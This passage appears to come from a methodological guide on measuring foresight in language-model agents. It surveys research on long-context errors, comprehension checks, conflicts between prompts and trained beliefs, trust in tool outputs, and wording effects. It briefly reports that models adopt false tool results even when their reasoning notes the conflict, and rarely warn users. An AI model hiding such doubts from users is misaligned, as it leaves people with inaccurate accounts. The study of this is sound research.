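A model can overlook a relevant figure in a long prompt. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a school maths problem either in the middle of filler text or at the end. When the filler consisted of similar problems without solutions, the four newest of their nine models scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower with the problem in the middle. With worked solutions as filler, three of those four lost at most four points. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers from the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem. In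 prompts of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within four points of their end-position accuracy. An experimenter should therefore put the consequences directly before the request to choose, especially if the prompt also contains similar figures from earlier decisions.

Finding a single fact is easier. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions no less accurately when the fact was in the middle of a long prompt. But a model that can find a figure may still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), two small open models became much less accurate at solving problems as prompts grew to about 30,000 tokens, even though they could recite the evidence they needed almost as well as from short prompts.

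A model can also attach an outcome to the wrong option. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) gave 16 small open models a list of eight names, each paired with a task, followed by some random text and a question about one name's task. The two best models were right 97.9% and 94.3% of the time, but the other 14 were wrong between a third and nine tenths of the time. When those 14 answered wrongly, a simple classifier that read their internal activity still picked the right task about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Some of the models had apparently represented the right pairing internally but not used it to answer.

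Larger models rarely make this mistake with plain sentences. Most models in *Slot Machines* (2026) were nearly perfect on these, but even Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 often failed when a sentence tied facts about two entities to the same word. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Giving each option its own line is safer than writing "A and B pay 10 and 4 now." Using few options probably helps too, since *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that the number of items affects how models retrieve such pairings more than the length of the text does.

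The mix-up can also happen when the agent acts. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes agents that called the right email tool but addressed the message to the wrong person named Alex. An agent could likewise decide on option B but submit option A by mistake.

Models can make mistakes with dates that require calendar arithmetic. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested them on difficult cases such as clock changes and the international date line. On 500 realistically worded questions, GPT-5-nano scored 73.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%, and four small open models scored between 10% and 28%. Numbering the steps, as in the A/B example, avoids this arithmetic.

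A model can repeat a probability correctly and still misjudge what follows from it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran a ten-round game for six players, who started with 40 units each. In every round, each player added nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. If the total reached 120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost everything with a stated probability. All five models that played could restate this probability every time. Huynh and colleagues then asked which of two strategies was worth more on average. One was to add 2 units every round, reach the target and keep 20 for certain. The other was to add nothing, miss the target and keep 40 or lose everything. At a 90% risk of losing everything, adding nothing is worth only 4 units on average, but Qwen3-235B rated it higher in all 30 of its answers.

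The last common problem is errors in adding up the payments. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made errors when adding two 20-digit numbers, though a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better. No foresight test needs numbers that long. Adding a long list of payments is more like the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where models looked up values and kept a running total over many turns. They were much more accurate when they only looked up values or only added them than when they did both.

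*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a game about companies racing to develop AI. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. Showing it a verified calculator result raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 75.6%.

### Three checks of increasing difficulty

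For the A/B example, the experimenter can ask the agent to restate a payment, compare totals and make an easy choice.

| Check | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restate | What does option B pay after step 0, and at which step? | 12, at step five |
| Compare | Which option pays more in total, A or B? | B, with 16 against 10 |
| Choose | Option C pays 4 now and 12 at step five. Option D pays 3 now and 2 at step five. Which do you take? | C |

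An agent that has lost track of the 12, or linked it to A, should fail the first check. The second check also requires the agent to add. Its answer is a fact, not a preference, so an impatient agent can answer "B" and still choose A in the real decision.

In the third check, C is better at every date on which either option pays. If the agent gives weight w₀ to payments now and w₅ to payments at step five, C's score exceeds D's by

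(4 − 3) × w₀ + (12 − 2) × w₅

C scores higher than D at any discount factor or planning horizon, as long as the agent gives some weight to the present and doesn't count later gains as losses. With γ = 0.8, C scores 7.9 and D scores 3.7. An agent that ignores everything after step three scores C at 4 and D at 3. An agent that picks D has therefore probably misread the options or mixed up their labels.

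The sizes of the payments determine whether the check catches a mistake. If an agent with γ = 0.8 swaps the two late payments by mistake, it scores C at 4.7 and D at 6.9 and fails the check. If D's late payment were 11 instead of 2, the same mistake would leave C ahead and the agent would pass. An agent that reads only the first payment also passes, so this check can't replace the first check. A guess is right half the time, so the experimenter should use several such pairs and vary which option comes first. An agent that guesses gets five out of five right only 3% of the time.

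Huynh and colleagues' game contains a version of each check. When the risk of disaster is zero, paying into the pool costs the player money and helps nobody, so paying nothing is better whatever the others do.

| Model | Restated the rules | Compared the strategies correctly | Paid at zero risk, out of 40 | Paid at zero risk with the goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 20.9 | 0.3 |
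| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 99% | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 84% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 33% | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 46% | 37.4 | 36.7 |

The perfect scores for restating rules are weak evidence that a model can use them. The last two columns also show a weakness in the third check. The original prompt never stated the player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk, and Qwen3-235B paid far less. Neutral wording alone had changed little, so the original prompt had probably left the goal unclear to these models. The third check should therefore tell the agent that larger payments are better for it, without mentioning totals or timing.

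### Asking in a copy of the conversation

In experiments with people, the same person has to answer the questions and make the choice. Participants in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) had up to three attempts to work out six costs correctly before the task began, and the researchers removed anyone who failed. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes such questions as an effective way to assess understanding, and mentions that some researchers use the scores in their analysis instead of removing participants.

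Either way, the questions may affect later behavior. Nakamura and Imai (2026) warn in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* that an early check can prime people and change their later responses. Similarly, asking an agent about B's payment at step five might draw its attention to that payment and lead it to choose B.

With a language-model agent, the experimenter can save the conversation once the agent has read the decision and the supplied consequences, then make copies of it. One copy makes the choice, and each comprehension question goes to a separate copy, so the questions can't influence the choice and an easy question can't give away the answer to a harder one.

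Huynh and colleagues checked the agents' understanding 4,500 times over 150 games. For each check, they took the prompt for a decision, replaced its final instruction with a question, and kept the answer out of the game. Earlier, *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) had tested language models playing the prisoner's dilemma with questions about rules, past moves and running totals.

Most models' output involves some chance, so one copy of the agent might misread a figure that another gets right. It is therefore better to put each question to, say, ten copies and record a pass rate for each decision.

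The wording and scoring of the questions can also make an agent look confused when it isn't. Huynh and colleagues had to drop a question about how much cash a player would have on average after paying nothing and missing the target. They meant over the whole game, but when asked halfway through, Claude Haiku 4.5 often calculated from the money it had left, which was a reasonable reading. In Pham and colleagues' audit, Qwen2.5-7B followed the required one-line format in only 32.1% of its outputs, though their software could recover an answer from all of them. An experimenter who marked the misformatted outputs as wrong would greatly underestimate what the model understood.

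### Adjusting the effect for misunderstanding

Suppose the agent picks the long-term option in 35% of decisions in the baseline arm and 59% in the supplied arm, and that it passes the check in 80% of supplied cases. The raw effect is 24 points. It averages over cases in which the agent understood the consequences and cases in which it didn't. If the information had no effect on the second group, then

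24 = 0.8 × (effect among those who understood) + 0.2 × 0

so the effect among those who understood is 24 / 0.8 = 30 points.

That assumption may be false. If the agent sometimes thought the 12 belonged to A, the message could have moved the misread cases 10 points toward A. The effect among the other cases would then be (24 + 2) / 0.8 = 32.5 points. If the tone of the message instead moved the misread cases 10 points toward B, the effect among the other cases would be (24 - 2) / 0.8 = 27.5 points.

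The pass rate can also misstate how many cases the agent understood. Suppose the check was a single question with two possible answers, and the agent guessed whenever it didn't understand. An 80% pass rate would then mean that it understood only 60% of cases and guessed correctly in half of the remaining 40%. The adjusted effect would be 24 / 0.6 = 40 points.

A check can also fail people who did understand, which makes the adjusted effect too large. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment that gave people ten tips for spotting false news. Only 66% of those who got the tips answered all three comprehension questions correctly, but people who missed one could still have used some of the tips. Dividing the raw effect by the pass rate therefore exaggerated it. Nakamura and Imai's method uses three imperfect checks to estimate how many people really understood, provided that the checks' errors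 are independent. Their estimates lay between the raw effect and the one from dividing by the pass rate. An experimenter using this method would need three separate questions about the same point. Restating a payment and adding up a total could not be two of them, because they test different abilities.

It is tempting to drop the cases that failed the check and compare the rest with the baseline arm. This biases the result, because the baseline arm still contains the kinds of decisions on which the agent would have failed. These figures fit the example:

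| Decisions | Share | Chose B, baseline arm | Chose B, supplied arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent passes the check | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Agent fails the check | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 35% | 59% |

The true effect among decisions that the agent understood is 70 − 40 = 30 points. Dropping the failures only from the supplied arm gives 70 − 35 = 35 points. Even if the information had no effect, the agent would choose B in 40% of the decisions that passed and 35% of all baseline decisions, so the experimenter would report a false effect of 5 points. If the agent had been more likely to choose B in the decisions it misread, the estimate would be too low instead of too high.

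Experimenters who study people can't easily fix this, since they don't know which members of the control group would have failed. With a software agent, the same decisions appear in both arms. If the agent consistently misreads certain decisions, the experimenter can remove them from both arms and recover the 30 points. If failures occur at random across all decisions, this doesn't work and the experimenter has to use the division. The experimenter should also report the raw 24 points, because that figure doesn't depend on the check.

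### What a passed check leaves open

A null result is more informative when the agent has passed the checks. The earlier calculation gave an agent with limited foresight only an 80% chance of switching to B, partly because it might misread the message. If passing the checks raises that chance to 90%, a null result lowers the probability of limited foresight to 0.10 instead of 0.19. But the probabilities of short-horizon preference and failure to use are then 0.56 and 0.33, so the checks are almost no help in telling those two apart.

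A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent used its understanding when it chose. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave two small models a task that prohibited moving or deleting locked files. With an accurate table of the locks placed directly before the command, Qwen3-8B could identify the locked files almost perfectly. Yet 32% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule when it acted without reasoning first, compared with 6% when it wrote out its own reasoning. A question may prompt a calculation that a request to choose does not, so the experimenter should allow the same amount of reasoning in both copies.

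The gap can also appear in larger models. At a 10% risk of disaster, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always answered that paying nothing was worth more on average. Players that gave this answer still paid about 20 units, the same as at a 90% risk. Huynh and colleagues note that a strongly risk-averse player could do this without contradiction.

Finally, a model can repeat a statement it doesn't believe. It can answer that B pays 12 at step five just by copying the figures from its prompt, whether or not it expects the payment to arrive.

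## When supplied consequences contradict what the model believes

An agent may disbelieve the supplied consequences because of what it learned in training. Suppose a coding agent is told that clean code will make the next five changes quicker. If its training text described many clean-up projects that overran, it may expect the clean version to take more time than it saves, and write the hasty version for that reason. Researchers call a disagreement between a model's prompt and what it learned in training a context-memory conflict.

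An experimenter who sees this agent stay with the hasty version could mistake its disbelief for a short-horizon preference.

How much an agent should revise a probability estimate depends on what the estimate was beforehand. Suppose a patient agent has its own estimate of the chance that B's 12 will arrive, and estimates that the message is nine times as likely to appear if the 12 is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule then multiplies the agent's odds that the 12 will arrive by 9.

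| Agent's own estimate that the 12 arrives | B's score before the message | Estimate after the message | B's score after the message | Choice after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 8.8 | 0.86 | 14.3 | B |
| 0.20 | 6.4 | 0.69 | 12.3 | B |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 0.32 | 7.9 | A |

Before the message, the agent chooses A in every row. Afterwards, it switches to B only if its own estimate was above 0.10. If its estimate was below 0.10, staying with A is reasonable given its beliefs.

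### What decides which source wins

Early experiments on language models seemed to contradict each other. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of them. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a passage that contradicted what they believed about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed such a passage about 96% of the time. Longpre's team had swapped one name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text no longer fitted it. Xie's team used fluent passages that supported the false answer throughout.

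In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (April 2024) measured how often models were right to trust a document. They asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, first without a document and then with one that contained the answer. They also altered the document's answer, with changes ranging from slight to absurd.

| Model | Kept its own correct answer against a wrong document | Adopted the wrong document's answer | Gave neither answer | Adopted a correct document's answer when its own was wrong |
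|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

These models are long out of date, but the study found that a model's choice between a document and its own answer depends on how plausible the document is and how confident the model is, and later work shows both influences too. GPT-4o accepted a document that gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 45 mg, when the true figure is 30, but rejected one that gave 300. For every 10-point rise in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

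An agent's doubts about the consequences it is told are a problem for a foresight test, because the delayed outcomes it is least likely to predict are often surprising, and it has the most reason to doubt surprising outcomes.

What the task asks for matters too. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) selected questions that a model answered consistently across different phrasings. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to the gravity of Mars, and an absurd one to a dance party.

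The researchers used the same conflicts in five tasks. The model had to copy a sentence, answer from the passage alone, answer from its own knowledge alone, report both views, or answer from two conflicting passages with no instruction about which to trust. Conflict made little difference to copying. But when GPT-5.2 answered from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it answered from the passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. GPT-5.2 evidently couldn't completely ignore the passage or its own knowledge when told to.

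Jeripity Venkata found that instructions had a stronger effect. He gave five models a false sentence and a question about it. When the prompt told them to use only the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% for Llama 4 Maverick and 71% for DeepSeek V3. His task was probably easier than Sun and colleagues', because the sentence stated the answer outright. His models also held weaker beliefs, since they answered only 40% to 62% of his main set of questions correctly without help.

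Telling an agent to treat the supplied consequences as certain is likely to reduce disbelief, but the agent may then choose as if it were solving a hypothetical problem. Its choice would show how it weighs a later payoff it takes for granted, but not whether it would believe the same forecast in real work.

An agent may also defend a view it has just expressed. In his main experiment, Jeripity Venkata used 450 factual questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each fact was. He showed the model a false sentence alone or after it had answered the question in the same conversation.

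| Model | Followed the false sentence when shown alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

The comparison is slightly confounded because the later message also included a statement that a new source disagreed. DeepSeek V3 also gave neither answer in about a quarter of these cases, so part of its drop comes from hedging. However, GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when it was only told, in a single message, what it had said earlier, so a real earlier answer in the conversation seems to matter more than a report of one.

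Adding supporting text usually makes a model more likely to follow the prompt, even when the text adds little evidence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked what the capital is. When the researchers replaced the bare claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the prompt more often, with a median rise of 19 points. Stating the claim twice was enough to make models in the Pythia family follow it 85% to 97% of the time.

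Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage could increase a model's reliance on it as much as adding an explanation of the disagreement. But repetition adds no information, so a foresight test should state each consequence once and give both options equal space. A sentence on how the experimenter computed the outcomes gives the agent a reason to believe them.

Small changes in the question can have even larger effects. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital in the question-and-answer format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues fed the models raw text without the usual chat format and read only the first ten tokens of the answer, so a modern assistant with time to reason may answer more consistently. The rule that well-known facts resist contradiction held in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-32B,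 the largest.

The wording of a claim also affects how persuasive it is to a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 open models. Formal language, appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that" were more persuasive than average. Claims with "might" and reports of what someone else believes were less persuasive.

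Counterfactuals also did badly, but that is no reason to avoid ordinary forecasts of what would happen if an agent chose B. A typical counterfactual in this test was that if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. The answer "Paris" is consistent with that sentence. The result better supports stating uncertainty as a number and using the same form for both options, so that a vague "might" doesn't weaken only one of them.

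### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates its internal representation of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues used a method called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model favoured after each layer. A clear preference for either the prompt's answer or the memorised one appeared only in the second half of the layers. The model may therefore choose between the two answers in its later layers, although the logit lens can miss information in earlier layers that isn't yet in a form it can decode.

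Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that determine the outcome of the conflict. Some attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, mostly promote the answer in the prompt, while others mostly promote the memorised one. This suggests that an experimenter could control the outcome by switching off the right heads. But Fouilhé and colleagues point to work by Li, Chen and Tong in which heads swapped roles after a slight change in the conflict, so reading an agent's belief from a few heads would be unreliable.

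A prompt can also contradict itself. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity registered conflicts between passages, but the models still favoured the earlier ones. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document had 69% of the measured influence. In a foresight test, the task description normally comes before the supplied consequences. If the description implies that investments rarely pay off, an agent may ignore the later figure of 12 because the description came first, rather than because the figure conflicts with its training.

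### Results that arrive from tools

An agent that queries a simulator receives the consequences as the output of a tool. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how readily 14 models accept false tool outputs. The tools were a web search, a sub-agent (another language model that summarised documents) and a program that ran code for arithmetic. They replaced true results with plausible false ones. With six of the models, they also compared false information from a tool with the same information from the user.

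| Tool | Adopted the false result, 14 models | Adopted it on items the model got right unaided | From the tool, six models | From the user, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% | 40.2% | 1.8% |

The models almost never accepted a wrong calculation from the user, but often accepted one from the tool. Part of this gap may come from changes in the agents' access to tools and the structure of the conversation. Even so, an experimenter can't assume an agent will trust a simulator's output and a statement in the prompt equally.

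Stronger models had the same weakness. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false search results. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted 33% to 40% of them.

An agent can adopt a result while doubting it, so its use of a result is a poor measure of whether it believes that result. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Across search and code, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false results included a warning to the user. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of three open models could also distinguish true code outputs from false ones almost perfectly.

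In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) separated sensible trust from blind trust. They asked models 542 factual questions without tools, then supplied a tool result that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. These are the results for four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model's own answer | Tool's result | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept their own answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
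| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

None of the 120 responses the researchers checked by hand acknowledged the disagreement. Larger models did only slightly better, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model keeping its correct answer in 21% of cases. But the models had to give a best guess for every question, so some of the correct answers they abandoned may have been lucky.

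*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) found less deference to tools. Seven older models answered questions, mostly in mathematics and exam subjects, once from memory and once with tools. The two answers conflicted on 14% to 16% of questions for the three most consistent models and on 83% for the least consistent. The seven figures average 39.9%, although the paper's text gives 49.8%.

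When the models settled these conflicts, the four strongest wrongly chose the answer from memory about as often as they wrongly chose the tool's answer. The three weakest almost never wrongly chose the tool's answer. In this study, however, each model used the tools itself, and the weak models used them badly. For QwQ, one of the weak models, only the answer from memory was right on 33.4% of questions and only the answer from tools was right on 5.6%, so favoring memory was reasonable.

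### Distrust and over-trust

Models appear to over-trust a statement more often than they distrust it when they read a single plausible statement and have no settled view of their own. They are more likely to distrust it when they are confident, have just stated their own view, or find the claim absurd.

Distrust can hide limited foresight in a foresight test. Over-trust does less damage if the forecast is true, because the test requires the agent to believe that the 12 is coming, and an over-trusting agent will. But if the world model's forecast is wrong, an over-trusting agent will follow it into a bad choice, and an experimenter who counts every choice of B as far-sighted will wrongly count that one as well.

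General warnings are a poor way to reduce over-trust because they also make agents doubt true information. Varlamov and colleagues found that warning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about unreliable tools made it keep its correct answers 13 points more often but follow correct tools 7 points less often. Asking it to judge which source was more likely to be right changed the first rate by 32 points and the second by 9.

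Yang and colleagues got a better balance between rejecting false results and using true ones by telling agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls. Adoption of false code outputs fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and adoption of false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. Accuracy with true results barely changed. Telling agents to compare search results with their prior knowledge instead reduced adoption of false ones further, to 67.6%, but accuracy with true results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

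Reliability labels had only a small effect. Agents adopted 70.3% of false search results labeled low-reliability and 74.9% of those labeled high-reliability. Simply calling a forecast reliable is therefore unlikely to overcome a firm contrary belief.

### From facts to forecasts

Nearly all of this research concerns facts such as capitals, dates and film directors. Such a fact may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, but the model can't have memorised what option B will yield in a new task. Its expectations about B are more likely to come from general patterns, such as how often investments fail. These expectations may be as easy to override as its beliefs about obscure facts.

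Studies differ on whether models are easier to persuade about facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes experiments in which models were harder to persuade about such facts than about fixed ones. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results more often for fast-changing facts. Their agents may have lacked up-to-date answers, whereas Augenstein's team studied passages that conflicted with a model's existing knowledge. Augenstein also reports that models reject real documents less often than they do in tests with artificial conflicts.

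A forecast of an agent's own actions can also contradict what the agent expects to do. An agent that expects to stop an investment early has good reason to reject the claim that it will continue for five steps. A conditional message avoids this conflict by stating what B yields if the agent continues and what it yields if the agent stops.

Finally, to choose between A and B, the agent has to combine the forecast with its own aims, not just copy a supplied answer. If an agent repeats supplied facts 90% of the time, then 90% of forecasts won't necessarily affect its choices.

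### Asking for the agent's own forecast

Before supplying the consequences, the experimenter should ask the agent what it expects each option to yield, when, and how sure it is of that forecast. The experimenter should ask this in a separate copy of the conversation, as with comprehension checks. Otherwise the agent may stick to its forecast despite the supplied consequences, as Jeripity Venkata's models stuck to their answers.

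Researchers should ask for the agent's forecast in several wordings and allow "I don't know" as an answer. The agent probably has a real expectation if it gives the same forecast each time, but it probably has no firm opinion if its answers vary or it declines to answer.

The experimenter can then sort the decisions by whether the agent's forecast agrees with the supplied consequences, conflicts with them or is missing. After the agent reads the consequences, fresh copies give their forecasts again. Suppose the results look like this:

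| Agent's forecast beforehand | Chose B, baseline arm | Chose B, supplied arm | Forecast the 12 after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees: expects the 12 | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| No opinion | 20% | 65% | 90% |
| Conflicts: expects no late payoff | 20% | 30% | 20% |

If the groups are equally large, the average shift is only 18 points, which understates how strongly the agents respond to a future they expect. Among the agents without an opinion, 90% came to expect the 12 and choices shifted by 45 points, or 45/0.9 = 50 points for each revised forecast. In the conflict group, only 20% came to expect it and choices shifted by 10 points, or 10/0.2 = 50 points for each revised forecast. The agents respond equally strongly in both groups once they expect the 12, so disbelief explains the small shift in the conflict group.

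If 90% of copies in the conflict group had revised their forecasts and the shift were still 10 points, disbelief would be a poor explanation. A short-horizon preference or a failure to use the information would be more likely. In the group that agreed beforehand, the agent still chooses A in 30% of decisions despite expecting the 12, so something other than limited foresight or disbelief must be responsible. A large shift in that group would suggest that the message worked as a reminder or as a hint about which answer was wanted.

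This calculation assumes that the message affects choices only by changing forecasts, and that the copies of the agent giving forecasts resemble the copies making choices. The second forecast also has to measure what the agent believes. "What do you expect to happen if you choose B?" is therefore a better question than "According to the message, what happens if you choose B?", which the agent can answer by copying the message even if it doesn't believe it. Telling the agent to ignore the message would make its answer understate how much the message changed its beliefs.

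A further check can be to offer the agent a choice between two bets that each pay 1 at step five, one if B's 12 arrives and the other if a coin lands heads. An agent that considers the 12 more likely than not should bet on it, whatever its discount factor, because both bets pay at the same step. The check doesn't work for an agent that gives no weight to step five, since it has no reason to prefer either bet.

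### Removing the conflict or building trust

The experimenter can also avoid most conflicts by inventing an environment. Its resources, places and rules should be unfamiliar, and it should not include names such as "investment" or "loan", because the model already has expectations about them. *ClashEval* shows that models readily use information about things they don't know. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the questions about recent news correctly without a document and 97.1% with a correct one. Before using the environment, the experimenter should confirm that the agent can't guess which option brings the later benefit.

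The agent may act differently in familiar work than in an invented environment, so it is useful to also run a realistic version with the same payoffs and dates. If the agent shifts to B only in the invented version, contrary beliefs are a likely reason. The second forecasts in the realistic version can test this explanation.

Another way to reduce disbelief is to let the agent verify some forecasts. Suppose the agent initially thinks the source is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 90% accuracy by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After five correct forecasts, the odds are about 19 to 1, so the agent should be 95% sure that the source is right 90% of the time.

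These practice forecasts should concern decisions unrelated to the test. If waiting led to the better outcome in all of them, the agent might learn to choose the later reward without reading the forecast. The baseline arm needs the same practice rounds, so that the arms differ only in the consequences supplied for the test decisions. Instead of using practice rounds, an agent with a simulator can check a random sample of the forecasts itself.

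### Adding false consequences

An extra arm that supplies false consequences tests whether an agent follows anything it reads. This test is most useful on decisions where the agent correctly expects B to yield 12 and chooses B. The experimenter tells some copies of the agent that B yields nothing after step 0. If those copies switch to A and revise their forecasts, they have given up a correct belief because of one false statement. If they switch without revising their forecasts, they may be treating the message as an instruction.

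The false claims should vary in plausibility, as in *ClashEval*. For example, the tester could tell the agent that A pays a further 20 at step five, or a further 20 billion. If the agent accepts the absurd claim as often as the plausible one, that would suggest it isn't checking the claims against its own expectations.

If the agent had no forecast before and chooses B after learning about the 12, limited foresight is still a good explanation, even if the agent also follows false claims. But following false claims means that errors in the supplied consequences would directly affect its choices. False claims should be tested on separate copies of the agent, because an agent that discovers a false forecast may distrust later true ones.

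### Training a belief into the model

The experimenter could try to change the model's belief by training it on text that describes the consequences, instead of contradicting the belief in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata found that most models gave up answers about obscure facts more readily than answers about famous ones, so a model may also abandon the new belief when a prompt contradicts it if the belief rests on little training text. Augenstein warns that editing a model's knowledge can alter related facts and erase rarely mentioned ones.

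The experimenter should therefore test the new belief with reworded questions, questions about its implications, and prompts that contradict it, then compare the results with those for the model's ordinary beliefs about similar matters. Training can also change how a model weighs rewards or follows instructions, which would undermine the assumption that only the agent's knowledge changed. A control model trained on a similar amount of text about unrelated outcomes would help detect such changes.

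## Separating the information from its wording and implied instructions

The wording of the supplied consequences can push an agent toward option B even if the agent already knew about the later payment of 12. For example, the γ = 0.8 agent may take the message as a recommendation. A list of future payments may also draw an agent's attention to the future, even if the list contains no information new to the agent.

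### Spelling out zeros

A choice between $100 today and $150 in a year implies that the first option pays nothing in a year and the second pays nothing today. Gross, Magen and Dweck (2008), in *The Hidden-Zero Effect*, tested whether stating these zeros changes what people choose. They recruited two groups from the general public through online advertisements. One group chose between hypothetical sums, and the other knew that one of its choices would determine a real payment. The usual format gave one sum and one date for each option, and the other format added the zeros, as in "$100 today and $0 in a year" and "$0 today and $150 in a year".

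The formats are logically equivalent, but people took the smaller, sooner sum less often when they saw the zeros. The original study found a large effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and three later studies with 2,440 people found an average effect of 0.52.

According to *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, adding "$0 in a year" to the sooner option makes people more patient, but adding "$0 today" to the later option has no effect. Gross and colleagues suggest that the zeros may make people see each option as a sequence and prefer the one that improves, or may remind them of what they give up. The reminder explanation fits the asymmetry well, because someone who waits for $150 already knows that they get nothing today. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) similarly proposes that people already think of a delayed payment as covering the whole wait,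 while the added zero makes them see an immediate payment as a sequence.

Other small changes in wording affect people's patience. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, counts 26 experiments that varied the description of the rewards, 25 of which found an effect on discounting. In three of these, people discounted less when the amounts included odd cents, such as $11.72 instead of $11.00. The count doesn't show how large the effects were.

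The dated list in the A/B example has the same problem, because it states that A pays "nothing at steps 1 to 5". This informs an agent that didn't know it, but may nudge an agent that already did toward B. To measure the nudge, the experimenter can take decisions where the agent already forecasts every payment correctly, then show the zeros to only some copies of the agent. Any difference between the two groups' choices comes from the wording.

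### Framing, order and anchors in language models

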